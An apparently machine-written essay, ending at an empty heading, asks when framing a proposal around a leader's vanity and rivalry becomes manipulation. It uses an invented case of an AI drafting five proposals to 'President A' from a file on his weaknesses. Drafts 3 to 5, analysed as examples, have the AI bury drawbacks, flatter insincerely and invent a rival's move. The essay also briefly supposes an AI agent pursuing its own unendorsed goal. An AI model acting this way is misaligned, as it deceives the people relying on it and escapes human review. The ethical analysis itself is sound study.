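# Tailoring proposals to leaders' selfish incentives, and when it becomes manipulation

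## The question and a worked case

People who want a leader to adopt a policy can argue from its merits, the reasons for and against it that concern the people it affects. They can also point to what the leader would gain, such as credit, a place in history, or the satisfaction of beating a competitor. A leader here is anyone whose decision binds others, such as the head of a government or company. Appeals to a leader's gain are old and common. Some people consider them manipulation, while others consider them ordinary persuasion, or sound institutional design, since leaders do not always act well without a reward. The disagreement now extends to artificial intelligence, because an AI system can write such appeals cheaply for anyone.

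In a well-documented example from 1978, President Jimmy Carter asked the CIA to steep him in the personalities of Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel before he hosted them at Camp David. Post (1979), in *Personality Profiles In Support Of The Camp David Summit*, describes the resulting profiles. One, "Sadat's Nobel Prize Complex", stressed Sadat's growing preoccupation with his role in history and the leverage this could provide in negotiations. Sadat also hated detail, and Henry Kissinger, as Secretary of State, had often got past a technical impasse by appealing to Sadat's long-range goals. Carter said afterwards that he would not change a word of the profiles, which shows how much he valued them but is weak evidence that playing on Sadat's sense of history produced the accords. The CIA has since built a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign leaders,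 according to The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025).

### The agreement and the file

In an invented case, two rival countries, led by President A and President B, could agree to warn each other before they test missiles. Real agreements of this type exist because a test can look like the start of an attack. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a strike by American submarines. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) traces such agreements back to the Cold War. Under a 1988 accord, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area of any long-range ballistic missile launch, and the study found no reported disruptions since. More ambitious schemes, such as a jointly staffed warning centre in Moscow, collapsed. India and Pakistan agreed on at least 72 hours'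 notice, according to the Arms Control Association, and left out cruise missiles.

A and B would borrow the Indian and Pakistani terms. China has resisted a formal arrangement with the United States, citing operational security and intelligence gathering, and A's generals likewise worry that B will know where to send ships to watch each test. They would also lose the freedom to test at short notice. We assume that the agreement would still be good for both populations on balance, so that only the means of winning A over are in doubt. But its benefits would attract little attention. In most years nothing newsworthy would happen, and the greatest benefit, if it ever came, would be avoiding a war.

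Someone now asks an AI for a proposal that A will accept. The AI has a file on A. According to the file, he craves renown, resents B and does not read annexes.

Both the craving and the resentment create selfish incentives, meaning benefits or costs to A personally rather than to the people he serves. His craving for renown is a status motive, a wish for esteem, credit or remembrance. *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (2015), a review of the psychological evidence, defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference people receive from others, which is distinct from power and money. It found support for the view that wanting status is a fundamental motive, so A may be unusual only in how much status he wants.

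His resentment of B is a rivalry motive, the wish to outdo a particular competitor even if it leaves him somewhat worse off. Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw, in *The Psychology of Rivalry*, treat rivalry as a relationship that exists in a competitor's mind and makes a contest feel more important, whatever is objectively at stake. It can lead people to act in economically irrational ways. Their example is Boston Scientific, which overpaid for the company Guidant largely because it was bidding against its rival Johnson & Johnson. Rivalry need not be mutual, so B may hardly think about A.

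The difference between these motives matters in a negotiation because the agreement needs B's signature as well as A's. A can have great renown without B losing anything, but he can outdo her only if she comes second.

### Five drafts

Incentive-framing is presenting a proposal so that its benefits to the leader personally stand out. The AI could write to A in at least five ways, which differ greatly in how they use this framing.

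In Draft 1, the AI changes the agreement itself by adding a clause that creates an annual prize, with published rules, for any head of government whose country has given proper notice of every test that year. Either president can win it, and the press and voters of both countries can read the clause. Because A wants renown, the prize gives him a real reason to keep notifying, and the AI doesn't need to slant its description of anything.

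Draft 2 leaves the terms unchanged. The AI writes, accurately, that signing first would probably bring A credit. It then gives the merits and drawbacks in full in the body of the proposal, including the generals' fears about B's ships.

Every sentence in Draft 3 is true. The first page explains how signing now would let A outdo B. The AI put the drawbacks in an annex, knowing from the file that A would not read it. Sadat's dislike of detail gave Kissinger a similar opportunity, although nothing in Post's account suggests that Kissinger used it to hide drawbacks.

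Draft 4 adds insincere praise. The AI writes that few statesmen alive can see as far as A does, and it has no grounds for thinking so. Diplomats often flatter each other like this in public. Post recounts a lunch at which Kissinger toasted Sadat's broad vision of history, Sadat credited Kissinger's negotiating skill instead, and Kissinger began again, until Madame Sadat, who knew the routine, sighed, "Oh no, here we go again." A man who craves renown may not recognize flattery in a private memo as routine.

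In Draft 5, the AI writes that B is about to sign and take the credit, but it has no evidence for this. Even if the claim turned out to be true, A would still be hurrying to beat a move the AI had made up.

### What counts as manipulation, and when it is wrong

Manipulation is usually defined by contrast with rational persuasion and coercion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes rational persuasion as offering relevant facts and sound reasons while being open about one's goals, so that it succeeds only if the case survives the target's scrutiny. The target is the person whose decision someone is trying to influence, here A. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper about how AI agents influence one another, defines coercion as threatening and imposing costs to change the incentives attached to the target's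 options. Manipulation is influence that is neither of these and that people presume to be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding. Akbulut and colleagues define it as deliberately bypassing or degrading the target's capacity to reason.

The prize in Draft 1 changes A's incentives, as a threat would, but he keeps every option he had and nobody penalises him for refusing. Refusing may have a downside if he minds B winning the prize, but nobody is threatening him with that. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". By that standard, changing A's situation with a prize differs from influencing his thinking with flattery or a buried annex. However, some writers also call it manipulation when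 one person rearranges another's circumstances to get a result.

Other cases are harder to classify. *Inter-Agent Influence* counts framings as persuasion, alongside information and arguments, as long as the target takes them into its reasoning, so the first page of Draft 3 would seem to qualify. Under the DeepMind definition, the annex matters, and so does the AI's reason for putting the costs there. The truth of each sentence does not settle the question, because an author can manipulate readers by selecting which accurate information to present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises this worry about food labels. The same entry warns against treating every influence other than persuasion and coercion as manipulation. A candidate who dresses up for a job interview is not offering much of a reason to hire her, but it would be odd to call that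 manipulation. Philosophers have proposed definitions based on bypassed reasoning, trickery and pressure, but have not agreed on one.

Whether a draft manipulates A and whether it would be wrong to send it are separate questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them the identification question and the evaluation question, and Cohen (2025) makes the same division in *An Elusive Concept*. Careless answers to both can together lead to an implausible conclusion. If all influence except coercion and rational persuasion is manipulation, and manipulation is always wrong, then rational persuasion is the only permissible influence, and it is wrong to wear a suit to an interview to make a good impression.

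Separating the questions allows for more positions. Someone could think that Draft 5 is plainly manipulative but that sending it would still be right if war seemed close. Someone else could think the praise in Draft 4 is too obvious to manipulate anybody but still object to it as insincere.

Answers to the evaluation question also vary in strength. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences, because that would forbid an interrogator from manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A more moderate view is that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong in one respect, though other considerations may outweigh it. On that view, if Draft 2 would win A's signature, the AI has a moral reason to prefer it to any manipulative draft, however good the cause. A weaker view is that manipulation is presumed wrong, but in some settings isn't wrong at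 all, such as misdirecting an opponent in a game or, perhaps, overpraising a president in a toast.

Part of the disagreement is about what the harm is. Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm, the damage to a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the influence succeeds and the result is bad for that person. If a manipulative draft leads A to sign an agreement that serves him and his country well, he has suffered process harm but no outcome harm. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter would have little reason to object to the draft.

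### Whom the AI is working for

It is unclear who asked for a proposal that A will accept. If A or his office did, the AI is A's adviser. Its user is then also the person it is trying to persuade, and A depends on it to tell him things he would rather not hear.

Human advisers have reasons besides flattery to fail at this. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (2026) reports on a model by Robert Axelrod and Scott Page in which advisers endorse bad plans out of calculation. The model applies to plans that usually go well but are harmful on average. In an invented example, a plan gains 1 nine times in ten and loses 20 the tenth time, so its median result is positive but its expected value is −1.1. An adviser whom the leader rewards for good results will usually benefit from endorsing such a plan. Axelrod and Page add that the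 leader may be unable to tell this adviser from a wise one. Missile notification has the opposite profile, since it is a small nuisance in most years but, very rarely, averts a catastrophe. By the same logic, an adviser who cared about his own standing might talk A out of it.

The AI could also draft for someone who wants to influence the leader, such as B's foreign ministry, a peace group, or A's own defence minister. The user and the target are then different people. A will expect advocacy from a foreign ministry and discount it, but he will probably be less guarded with his own minister. In either case, he may not know that an AI wrote the text using a file on his weaknesses.

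The AI may instead be an agent pursuing a goal of its own. It might have decided on its own to seek the agreement while carrying out a broad instruction, or training might have left it with an aim that nobody chose. Possibly no human has read and endorsed the draft. It is also unclear whether manipulation requires human-like intention, and philosophers disagree about what to call the influence of a system that lacks it.

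Sending the same draft can be a different act depending on who sends it. An adviser who writes Draft 3 hides the costs from the person relying on the adviser to find them. A would roughly expect a one-sided pitch from B's foreign ministry. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan argues that manipulation, when it is immoral, violates the terms of the relationship between the two parties. If she is right, nobody can judge a draft without knowing who sent it.

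People who study influence would sort the five drafts differently. Economists who work on mechanism design, the choice of rules and payoffs so that self-interested people produce a desired outcome, favour changing the payoffs openly. A tradition in diplomacy recommends speaking to the other side's interests and honour. Defenders of nudges, which steer choices through presentation without removing options, point out that every proposal has to put something first, and conclude that its author should choose the order deliberately and openly. Some philosophers object that such appeals spoil the leader's reasoning, and others that they use his vanity or resentment to influence him. People also disagree about whether someone with power over millions can claim the same protection as a patient or a shopper. AI developers have the added practical need for a rule that they can train into a model that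 drafts proposals for presidents, and that they can test.

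## The case from mechanism design: change the payoffs openly

An economist would probably start with Draft 1, which offers a public prize to presidents who give notice of their tests. It takes A's craving for renown as given and lets him satisfy it by doing something useful. Defenders of this approach see nothing devious in it. They argue that constitutions and markets have always worked this way.

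### Rules written for knaves

Hume's *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741) endorses the maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man "a knave" who pursues only his private interest, and should use that interest to make him serve the public. Otherwise a country's liberty would depend on the good will of its rulers, which Hume considered no security at all. He found it strange "that a maxim should be true in politics, which is false in fact", and he explained it by how groups behave. Honour restrains most people in private life, but a man who serves his party can count on its approval whatever outsiders think. And because assemblies decide by majority, if self-interest sways only the majority, the whole body still acts as if none of its members cared about the public.

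This explanation fits A only loosely, because he decides alone and under his own name. He also craves esteem, so honour may restrain him more than it would a senator. The maxim is still a sensible precaution, since nobody knows who will succeed him.

Hume also drew a line between acceptable and unacceptable rewards. He thought the House of Commons, which had enough power to take over the whole constitution, held back because the crown could offer its members offices and honours. He defended this practice, which critics called corruption, but compared private bribery to the use of spies, "scarcely justifiable in a good minister". A prize with published rules resembles the honours he defended, while a payment into A's bank account would be a bribe and would breach A's duties of office.

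Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 51*, applied similar reasoning to the American separation of powers. He argued that each officeholder needed "personal motives", as well as legal means, to resist the other branches: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He described this as using "opposite and rival interests" to make up for a lack of better motives, and he saw the same policy throughout private and public life. A president who resents Congress, for example, will guard his own powers, and the public benefits even if he doesn't intend it.

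Madison called such devices "auxiliary precautions" and considered dependence on the people the primary control. He was also designing offices for whoever might hold them, whereas the AI has read a file on A. The prize is still partly general, because B and A's successors can win it too. It would work even if the file contained an error, provided A likes recognition at all.

Adam Smith made the corresponding point about trade in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). We get our dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because selling it to us is in their interest. "We address ourselves, not to their humanity but to their self-love", he wrote. Smith was describing what people say as well as what they pay, so his remark also supports some incentive-framing. Nobody thinks a customer manipulates the baker by offering him money instead of asking for charity. But the baker is selling his own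 bread, while A is deciding for millions of people, so whatever rewards A also has to serve them.

### What the designer has to get right

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules specifying what each participant may do and what follows from each combination of choices. The designer starts with the outcome she wants and works backwards to the rules. Usually the participants know things she doesn't. For example, only A's side knows how much his generals would lose by giving notice.

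A mechanism is incentive-compatible if each participant does best by acting as the designer intends. When the intended act is to report private information truthfully, the strongest version of the condition is

u_i(f(t_i, t_others), t_i) ≥ u_i(f(s_i, t_others), t_i).

Here t_i is participant i's private information, s_i is any false report he might make, t_others is what the others report, f is the rule that turns reports into an outcome, and u_i is how much he values that outcome. The inequality must hold whatever the others report, so honesty is his best choice even if he can't predict their reports. A weaker version requires only that honesty is best on average, given what he expects them to report.

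The participation constraint is a separate condition requiring that each participant expect to do at least as well by joining as by staying out. A tax collector can ignore it, but a treaty between two sovereign states has to satisfy it for both, because either can refuse to sign.

By the revelation principle, any outcome that a set of rules produces when participants play as well as they can is also achievable with a scheme in which they report their private information truthfully. Suppose a trusted mediator asks each participant for his private information and then plays for him exactly as he would have played under the original rules. Nobody gains by lying to her, because a lie would only make her play a strategy that the participant could have chosen himself and did not.

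The principle concerns the honesty of the participants, and it assumes that they understand the rules and trust the mediator to follow them. It doesn't cover Draft 5, because there A would be acting on a false belief that the AI had given him. It also doesn't guarantee that truthful reports are cheap. If A would give notice in return for a small prize but could get a larger one by exaggerating his generals' losses, the designer has to pay him enough that he gains nothing by exaggerating. A flat prize does this crudely, by paying an easily persuaded president as much as a reluctant one.

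### Pricing the prize

Some invented numbers show how large the prize would have to be. Suppose each president values the outcomes as follows, doing best when only the other gives notice, because he then learns about the other side's tests while keeping his own secret.

| | B notifies | B does not notify |
|---|---|---|
| **A notifies** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A does not notify** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

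Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by staying silent than by notifying. The same is true of B, so both stay silent and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by notifying. If any president who notifies also gets a prize worth p, A compares 3 + p with 4 when B notifies, and p with 1 when she doesn't. If p is greater than 1, notifying is better for him in both cases, which makes it his dominant choice.

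The prize must be larger if the presidents resent each other's gains. Suppose that each president subtracts r times the other's payoff from his or her own, prizes included. If B notifies, A gets (3 + p) − r(3 + p) by notifying and 4 − rp by staying silent. If she doesn't, he gets p − 4r by notifying and 1 − r by staying silent. In both cases, A does better by notifying when p > 1 + 3r. The 3r term arises because A's notice is always worth 3 to B, and he resents her gain. At r = 0.5 each prize must exceed 2.5, so the two prizes that would be earned must total more than 5.

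A contest is cheaper. Replace the separate prizes with a single prize P, which goes entirely to a lone notifier and which the presidents split if both notify. If B notifies, A now compares (3 + P/2)(1 − r) with 4 − rP, and he should notify if

P > 2(1 + 3r)/(1 + r).

At r = 0.5, that is 3.33. If B stays silent, a prize above 2.5 is enough, so any prize over 3.33 works in both cases, and one just above 3.33 costs about a third less than two separate prizes.

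The saving comes entirely from rivalry, since both schemes would cost 2 if r were zero. With separate prizes, A's notice doesn't affect B's prize, so his resentment of her can only be a reason to stay silent. In the contest, his notice also takes half the prize away from her, which he enjoys. But the contest offsets only part of the expense that rivalry adds. The contested prize still has to rise from 2 to 3.33 as r goes from 0 to 0.5, so anyone negotiating this agreement would prefer presidents who didn't resent each other.

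A contested prize of 4 is enough for every value of r below 1, so in that range the designer doesn't need to know how bitter A is, and doesn't need most of the file. Once r passes 1, A cares more about B's losses than about his own gains. He would then prefer both countries staying silent to both doing well, so the participation constraint fails and no equally shared prize will make him sign.

The table also exaggerates the need for a prize because it treats notification as a single decision. Presidents who expect to face each other every year have another reason to keep their word: if one stops notifying, the other will too. In this game, that threat is enough without a prize if each president values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. At r = 0.5 the required weight rises to about 71 percent, which is a lot to expect of a president near the end of his term. Still,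 the 1988 accord between Washington and Moscow has run without a prize and without a reported disruption. A prize may be more useful for getting A to sign than for making him comply afterwards.

In a contest with a prize of 4 where both sides notify, A would double his winnings if the judges disqualified B for a late notice. As a side effect, he has a reason to watch her closely, but also a reason to accuse her falsely. The close watching is useful, and Madison hoped for the same effect when he wrote that private interest could be a "centinel over the public rights".

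Honour may not divide as neatly as P. Sadat and Begin shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1978, and it's hard to say whether sharing it halved the honour for each man, left it undiminished, or spoiled it because of who the other winner was.

### Country rankings

Prizes for heads of government are rare, but international rankings work in a similar way. For about fifteen years the World Bank ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to do business. The Bank had no mandate to tell governments how to regulate, so it used the ranking to make them compete. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) quotes a 2005 Bank staff report on the appeal of a single rank: as in sports, "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

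Leaders personally set targets for their countries' rankings. King Abdullah said he wanted Saudi Arabia in the top ten by 2010. Vladimir Putin set a target of 20th place by 2018, up from 120th in 2011. Narendra Modi, who had campaigned on India's poor position, promised to reach 50th and later 30th, and then had India's states ranked to make them compete with each other. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, Rwanda cited one of the indicators in its national poverty reduction strategy.

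It is harder to establish how much of this the ranking caused. More than 50 governments had committees that used the index to plan reforms. Doshi and colleagues found that between 2007 and 2014 these countries made 2.7 reforms a year, against 1.2 elsewhere, and rose 11 places while the others fell 13. Governments that set up committees were presumably keener on reform to begin with. Each reform also moved them up about 1.03 places, compared with 0.55 for other countries, which suggests they chose reforms for their effect on the score. The researchers then tested whether the cost and difficulty of starting a business fell faster after 2006, when the full ranking began. After allowing for the existing downward trend, they found a clear break in only two of four measures, and the effects were small. They point out that the Bank had introduced its ratings gradually, so a sharp break was unlikely.

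In an experiment on rivalry, Indian citizens heard that India ranked 130th, along with varying information about China. Those who heard that China ranked high attached more importance to India's own position. But governments had a financial motive as well as a competitive one. In another experiment, 150 American investment professionals read about an unnamed emerging economy. Those who read that it ranked 130th were about one point less willing to recommend investing, on a seven-point scale, than those who saw no rank. A rank of 30th made no significant difference compared with no rank. A leader without any pride could therefore still reasonably fear a low rank, and we can't tell from the record of reforms which motive was stronger.

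A better score did not always mean better conditions. The ranking measured formal rules, and one comparison with surveys of firms found that those rules were only weakly related to how long things took in practice. Doshi and colleagues suggest an analogy with teaching to the test.

The World Bank, which compiled the rankings, had incentives of its own. It hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate irregularities, and *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) found that China had been about to fall from 78th to 85th while the Bank was seeking more capital from its members. The report concluded that first aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and then its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, pressured the staff. The staff changed three data points, and China stayed at 78th. Kim said his aides might have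 mistaken his wish to know the ranking for an instruction to improve it. Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, in a statement that niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* reproduces.

In the 2020 edition, staff altered Saudi Arabia's data to lift it above Jordan on a list of the most improved countries. A director who distrusted Azerbaijan's government also had them leave out three of its reforms that they had already checked. Many Bank employees pointed to a further conflict of interest, since the Bank sold governments advice on improving the conditions that it then scored. The World Bank (2021) discontinued the report that September.

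The competition motivated governments so strongly that the score became worth interfering with, and a prize that A and B both badly wanted would attract the same pressure. The judges would need to want nothing from either president. Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, outside audits and publication of the underlying data, and the prize's rules could include all three. Notification would also be easier to measure than a business climate, since the judges would only have to check whether B received the details in time.

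The Bank's replacement, Business Ready, rates regulations, public services and efficiency separately. Its first edition, in 2024, had no overall ranking (Site Selection, *New World Bank Business Ready Rankings Offer a More Transparent Version*). The competition continued, and by January 2026 a Philippine official was welcoming his country's overall position of 53rd out of 101 (The Manila Times, *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report*, 2026).

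### Changing the situation or changing the mind

Defenders of Draft 1 can say, following Raz, that it changes A's situation without interfering with his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a similar view from Claudia Mills, who applies "manipulation" only to some influences on a person's inner reasons, not to changes in the external features of the choice.

An example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow illustrates the distinction and its limits. A malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself, and the officer takes him to hospital. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules force her to admit anyone an officer brings in on those grounds. The malingerer has deceived the officer but not the psychiatrist. He has changed only her situation, yet he seems to have manipulated her too.

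Politicians do this all the time. The political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for the art of "structuring the world so you can win", and his examples include gerrymandering, strategic voting and amendments added to a bill to defeat it. Nobody has to deceive a voter to gerrymander a district. But heresthetic can also involve changing how people think about a choice. Discover Society's *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners* (2018) describes a form in which policy-makers reframe an unpopular policy to draw on attitudes that people already hold. That is close to what the AI does on the first page of Draft 3.

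Some cases fall on both sides. If a friend threatens to sulk unless you do as he wishes, he has changed your situation, because you can no longer refuse and keep him in a good mood. He has also put pressure directly on your feelings. Similarly, the World Bank's ranking changed each leader's situation by giving investors and voters new information, and it also gave leaders a number to be proud or ashamed of.

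So an adviser cannot show that a mechanism is acceptable just by saying that it changes the situation. Suppose the AI arranged for newspapers to announce that A was the favourite for the new prize before he had seen the agreement. He could still refuse, and he would believe nothing false, but refusing would now embarrass him in public. The AI would have done to A roughly what the malingerer did to the psychiatrist. Draft 1 is better because the prize is part of the agreement A is considering. He can read the clause, object to it, or ask for a different one before it takes effect. Defenders of nudges also face the question of whether this kind of openness is enough to excuse an influence.

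### When a reward does damage

Economists' own experiments provide a serious objection to Hume's maxim. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. Lateness roughly doubled there and stayed high after the fine was dropped. The usual explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, but the fine made lateness look like a service they could buy.

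Economists call it crowding out when a reward or penalty weakens a better existing motive. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes surveyed fifty experiments and found that this was common. Incentives also strengthened good motives, but less often. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes considered several explanations for crowding out, including that people infer from an incentive what its designer thinks of them, that they take it as a cue to which behaviour is appropriate, and that they dislike being controlled.

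If they are right, writing rules for knaves may make decent people behave more like knaves, a harm Hume did not consider. A's successor might have given notice out of duty. After some years of prizes, she might see notice as something presidents give for applause, and stop giving it when the applause stops. The danger is smaller with A himself, who doesn't seem to have much sense of duty for a prize to displace. An honour also differs from a fine, since it expresses admiration for the act and puts no price on neglecting it. But most of this evidence comes from ordinary people playing for small stakes, and it's unclear how far it applies to presidents.

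The political theorist Ruth Grant objects on other grounds. In *Strings Attached* (2011), she treats incentives as a form of power, alongside coercion and persuasion, and argues that none of the three is inherently innocent. In two of her examples, cited in the Cato Institute's review, a homeowner may rightly drive out an intruder at gunpoint, while a young man who charms a rich widow out of her money has used only persuasion. For Grant, an incentive isn't acceptable just because people can turn it down. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant*, she remarks that mice in a maze also have choices. She adds that people tend to find incentives insulting when they replace persuasion, micromanage, or interfere with a generous impulse, as when payment makes some people less willing to give blood.

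Grant judges every use of power by whether its purpose is legitimate, whether the response is voluntary, and how it affects the character of the people involved. Times Higher Education's *Strings Attached* traces these standards to a Kantian concern for treating people as moral agents, though its reviewer thinks the standard about purpose sounds more like a concern for consequences. Grant told the CFA Institute in an interview that voluntariness is not the problem with incentives, but that their effect on character is "a big issue".

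Draft 1 meets Grant's standard of purpose, since the agreement is good for both populations by assumption. It meets the standard of voluntariness as long as A can refuse without a penalty. It has trouble with the standard of character, especially if the prize is contested. A contested prize is cheaper because it gives each president a further reason to be pleased when the other fails, and two leaders with missiles might carry that attitude into their next dispute. Separate prizes cost more but don't reward ill will. Someone who takes Grant seriously would probably pay for separate prizes, and would also explain the merits of the agreement to A so that the prize doesn't replace persuasion.

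A follower of Madison could answer that A is too old to reform, and that his character matters less than whether a test sets off a war. That seems right if the prize is the only way to get the agreement, but less convincing if A would have signed for a smaller prize or a good argument.

### Which drafts this view allows

Draft 1 is the example to follow, provided the judges are independent and A can reject the clause. Draft 2 is also acceptable. A reward can motivate only someone who knows about it, so accurately telling A that he would get credit for signing first is much like Smith's customer telling the baker what she will pay.

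Draft 3 fails because of the participation constraint. If A would still sign after reading about B's ships, the AI gained nothing by putting that information in an annex. If he wouldn't, the current agreement isn't worth joining by his own standards, and the AI has hidden that when it should have improved the terms. However, a designer could treat A's reading habits as one more fact to exploit without violating the mathematics, so defenders of this approach have to add openness to the theory as a moral condition.

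The AI gives up nothing by praising A in Draft 4, and the praise doesn't depend on anything he does, so it gives him no reason to notify. An honour with published criteria gives him a reason to, because he can fail to earn it.

Draft 5 uses a false story about B's next move to hurry A. The story could work only if A's best choice depended on B's. A large enough prize would make A's best choice the same whatever B did, so the AI would have no use for the story.

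## The case from diplomacy: speak to the other side's interests and honour

Diplomats can rarely fund a prize for a foreign leader or change the rules of his office. They have to take his generals, his voters and his vanity as they are, and can adjust only the terms of the agreement and how they present it. The traditional advice is to find out what the other side wants, including what its leader wants for himself, and to show him how the agreement provides it. Diplomats who defend this approach see it as a way of respecting the person who has to agree.

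### A manual for ambassadors

François de Callières helped negotiate the Treaty of Ryswick for Louis XIV in 1697. In *On the manner of negotiating with princes*, published in 1716, he wrote that the "great secret of negotiation" was to bring out the parties' shared advantage. He added that a treaty would not last unless it benefited both. He told envoys to imagine having the prince's power, passions and prejudices, and then to ask how their own arguments would sound.

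Callières thought that princes' passions often overruled their interests, so an envoy had to learn what those passions were, and that flattering them was the easiest way to move a ruler. But he said an envoy should never give empty praise, applaud a bad act, or credit an intelligent king with qualities he lacks. Part of the reason was practical, since princes hear compliments all day and become good judges of them. He also opposed lying, because a successful lie leaves "a drop of poison behind". The deceived party wants revenge, and the envoy will have to negotiate again.

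Other parts of the book are harder to defend. Callières recommended paying spies and giving presents to the dancers who had easy access to a king. He admired a friend who gained sovereigns' good will by letting them win at cards. Sometimes, he wrote, an envoy had to exploit "the hatreds, passions, and jealousies" of the people he dealt with. The AI does this on the first page of Draft 3 when it tells A how to outdo B. Modern defenders of diplomacy mostly keep his advice about shared advantage and deserved praise, and leave out tactics such as losing at cards on purpose.

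### Writing the other side's speech

Roger Fisher and William Ury gave the modern version in *Getting to Yes* (1981). They distinguish a position, which is what someone demands, from an interest, which is the reason for demanding it. One of their examples is the Camp David talks over Sinai, which Carter hosted. Egypt and Israel both demanded territory, and every proposed border left one of them dissatisfied. But Egypt mainly wanted sovereignty and Israel mainly wanted security, so Egypt could have the whole peninsula back if it kept its tanks away from the border.

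Fisher had already argued in a 1969 book for giving an opponent a "yesable" proposition, as the Program on Negotiation's *Books by Roger Fisher* records. Such an offer is one the other side could realistically accept as it stands. In *The Maestro of Mediation*, an episode of The Negotiators podcast, Ury suggests testing a proposal by drafting the speech in which the other leader explains to his own constituency why he accepted it. If nobody can write a plausible speech, the proposal needs more work.

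A's speech is easy to write. He could say that his officers will no longer have to guess whether a launch from B's territory is a test, and that he signed first. But B has to give a speech too, and hers would be hard to write if A's were about how he had beaten her. Anyone applying Ury's test to both presidents would therefore drop the rivalry from Draft 3 and keep the credit from Draft 2.

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, explains why these speeches matter. He describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, then each side's constituents accept or reject it, either by a formal vote or by other means, such as the army or the unions refusing to cooperate. A side's "win-set" is all the tentative agreements its constituents would accept. Agreement is possible only where the two win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make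 success more likely.

A leader's own wishes matter because he can refuse an agreement that his constituents would accept. According to Putnam, perhaps 80 percent of the American public and Senate would have ratified the Versailles Treaty in 1919 with certain reservations, which Britain and France could also have accepted, but Woodrow Wilson would not accept them. Putnam therefore thinks it reasonable to ask what a leader gets out of an agreement. It may raise his standing at home, help him pass a policy he already favoured, or serve his own idea of the national interest. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, for example, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, posed as reluctant while other governments pushed him into a fiscal stimulus that he privately wanted.

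Putnam also expects negotiators to build up each other's popularity, since a popular leader can get more past his constituents. But this larger win-set also makes him easier to push around, because he can't plausibly say that his country would never accept a concession. If B praises A in public, she makes the agreement more likely and weakens one of his excuses for refusing her terms. Milne (2011) disputes Putnam's theory in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, using archival research into the Vietnam talks, so the theory is safer as a guide to what leaders may be weighing than as a law of how they behave.

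### Saving face over Cuba

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. Khrushchev needed a concession he could point to if he backed down, but Kennedy had to avoid looking as if he had traded away an ally's defences under threat.

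On 26 October Khrushchev suggested in a private letter that he could remove the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. He could then say publicly that he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba and that Cuba was now safe. The next day he publicly added a demand that the Americans take their Jupiter missiles out of Turkey. Several of Kennedy's advisers warned that NATO would see this as a betrayal, but Kennedy thought most people would consider it a fair trade.

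He answered the two demands separately. In a public letter he offered to promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its weapons under United Nations supervision, but avoided any commitment on Turkey. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months, provided Moscow never described this as part of a bargain. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he was withdrawing the missiles. Kennedy publicly welcomed his "statesmanlike decision" and told his own officials not to claim a victory. When Dobrynin brought a letter that put the Turkish promise in writing, Robert Kennedy gave it back. The United States had removed the Jupiters by the following April.

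About nine people in Washington knew of the promise. Kennedy hid it from his vice president, other members of the committee that had advised him throughout the crisis, Congress, the public, and the NATO allies, including Turkey. Khrushchev settled the crisis without consulting Fidel Castro, who learned of the withdrawal from the news. Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen admitted in 1989 that he had edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir to obscure the trade.

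Khrushchev knew all the terms, so Kennedy protected his honour without deceiving him. This is the strongest support the case gives the diplomats' argument. But Kennedy did deceive third parties, and some of them were harmed. In December 1962 a magazine article portrayed Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, as an appeaser for having suggested giving up the bases in Turkey, and readers could not know that Kennedy had made a similar trade. The secrecy also helped Kennedy's reputation more than Khrushchev's, since Khrushchev could boast publicly only of the promise not to invade Cuba. His colleagues held the crisis against him when they removed him in 1964.

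It's hard to say how much the face-saving contributed to the outcome, because Khrushchev was responding to a threat as well as an offer. Robert Kennedy had warned Dobrynin that the United States would remove the missiles by force if the Soviet Union did not.

### The argument from role

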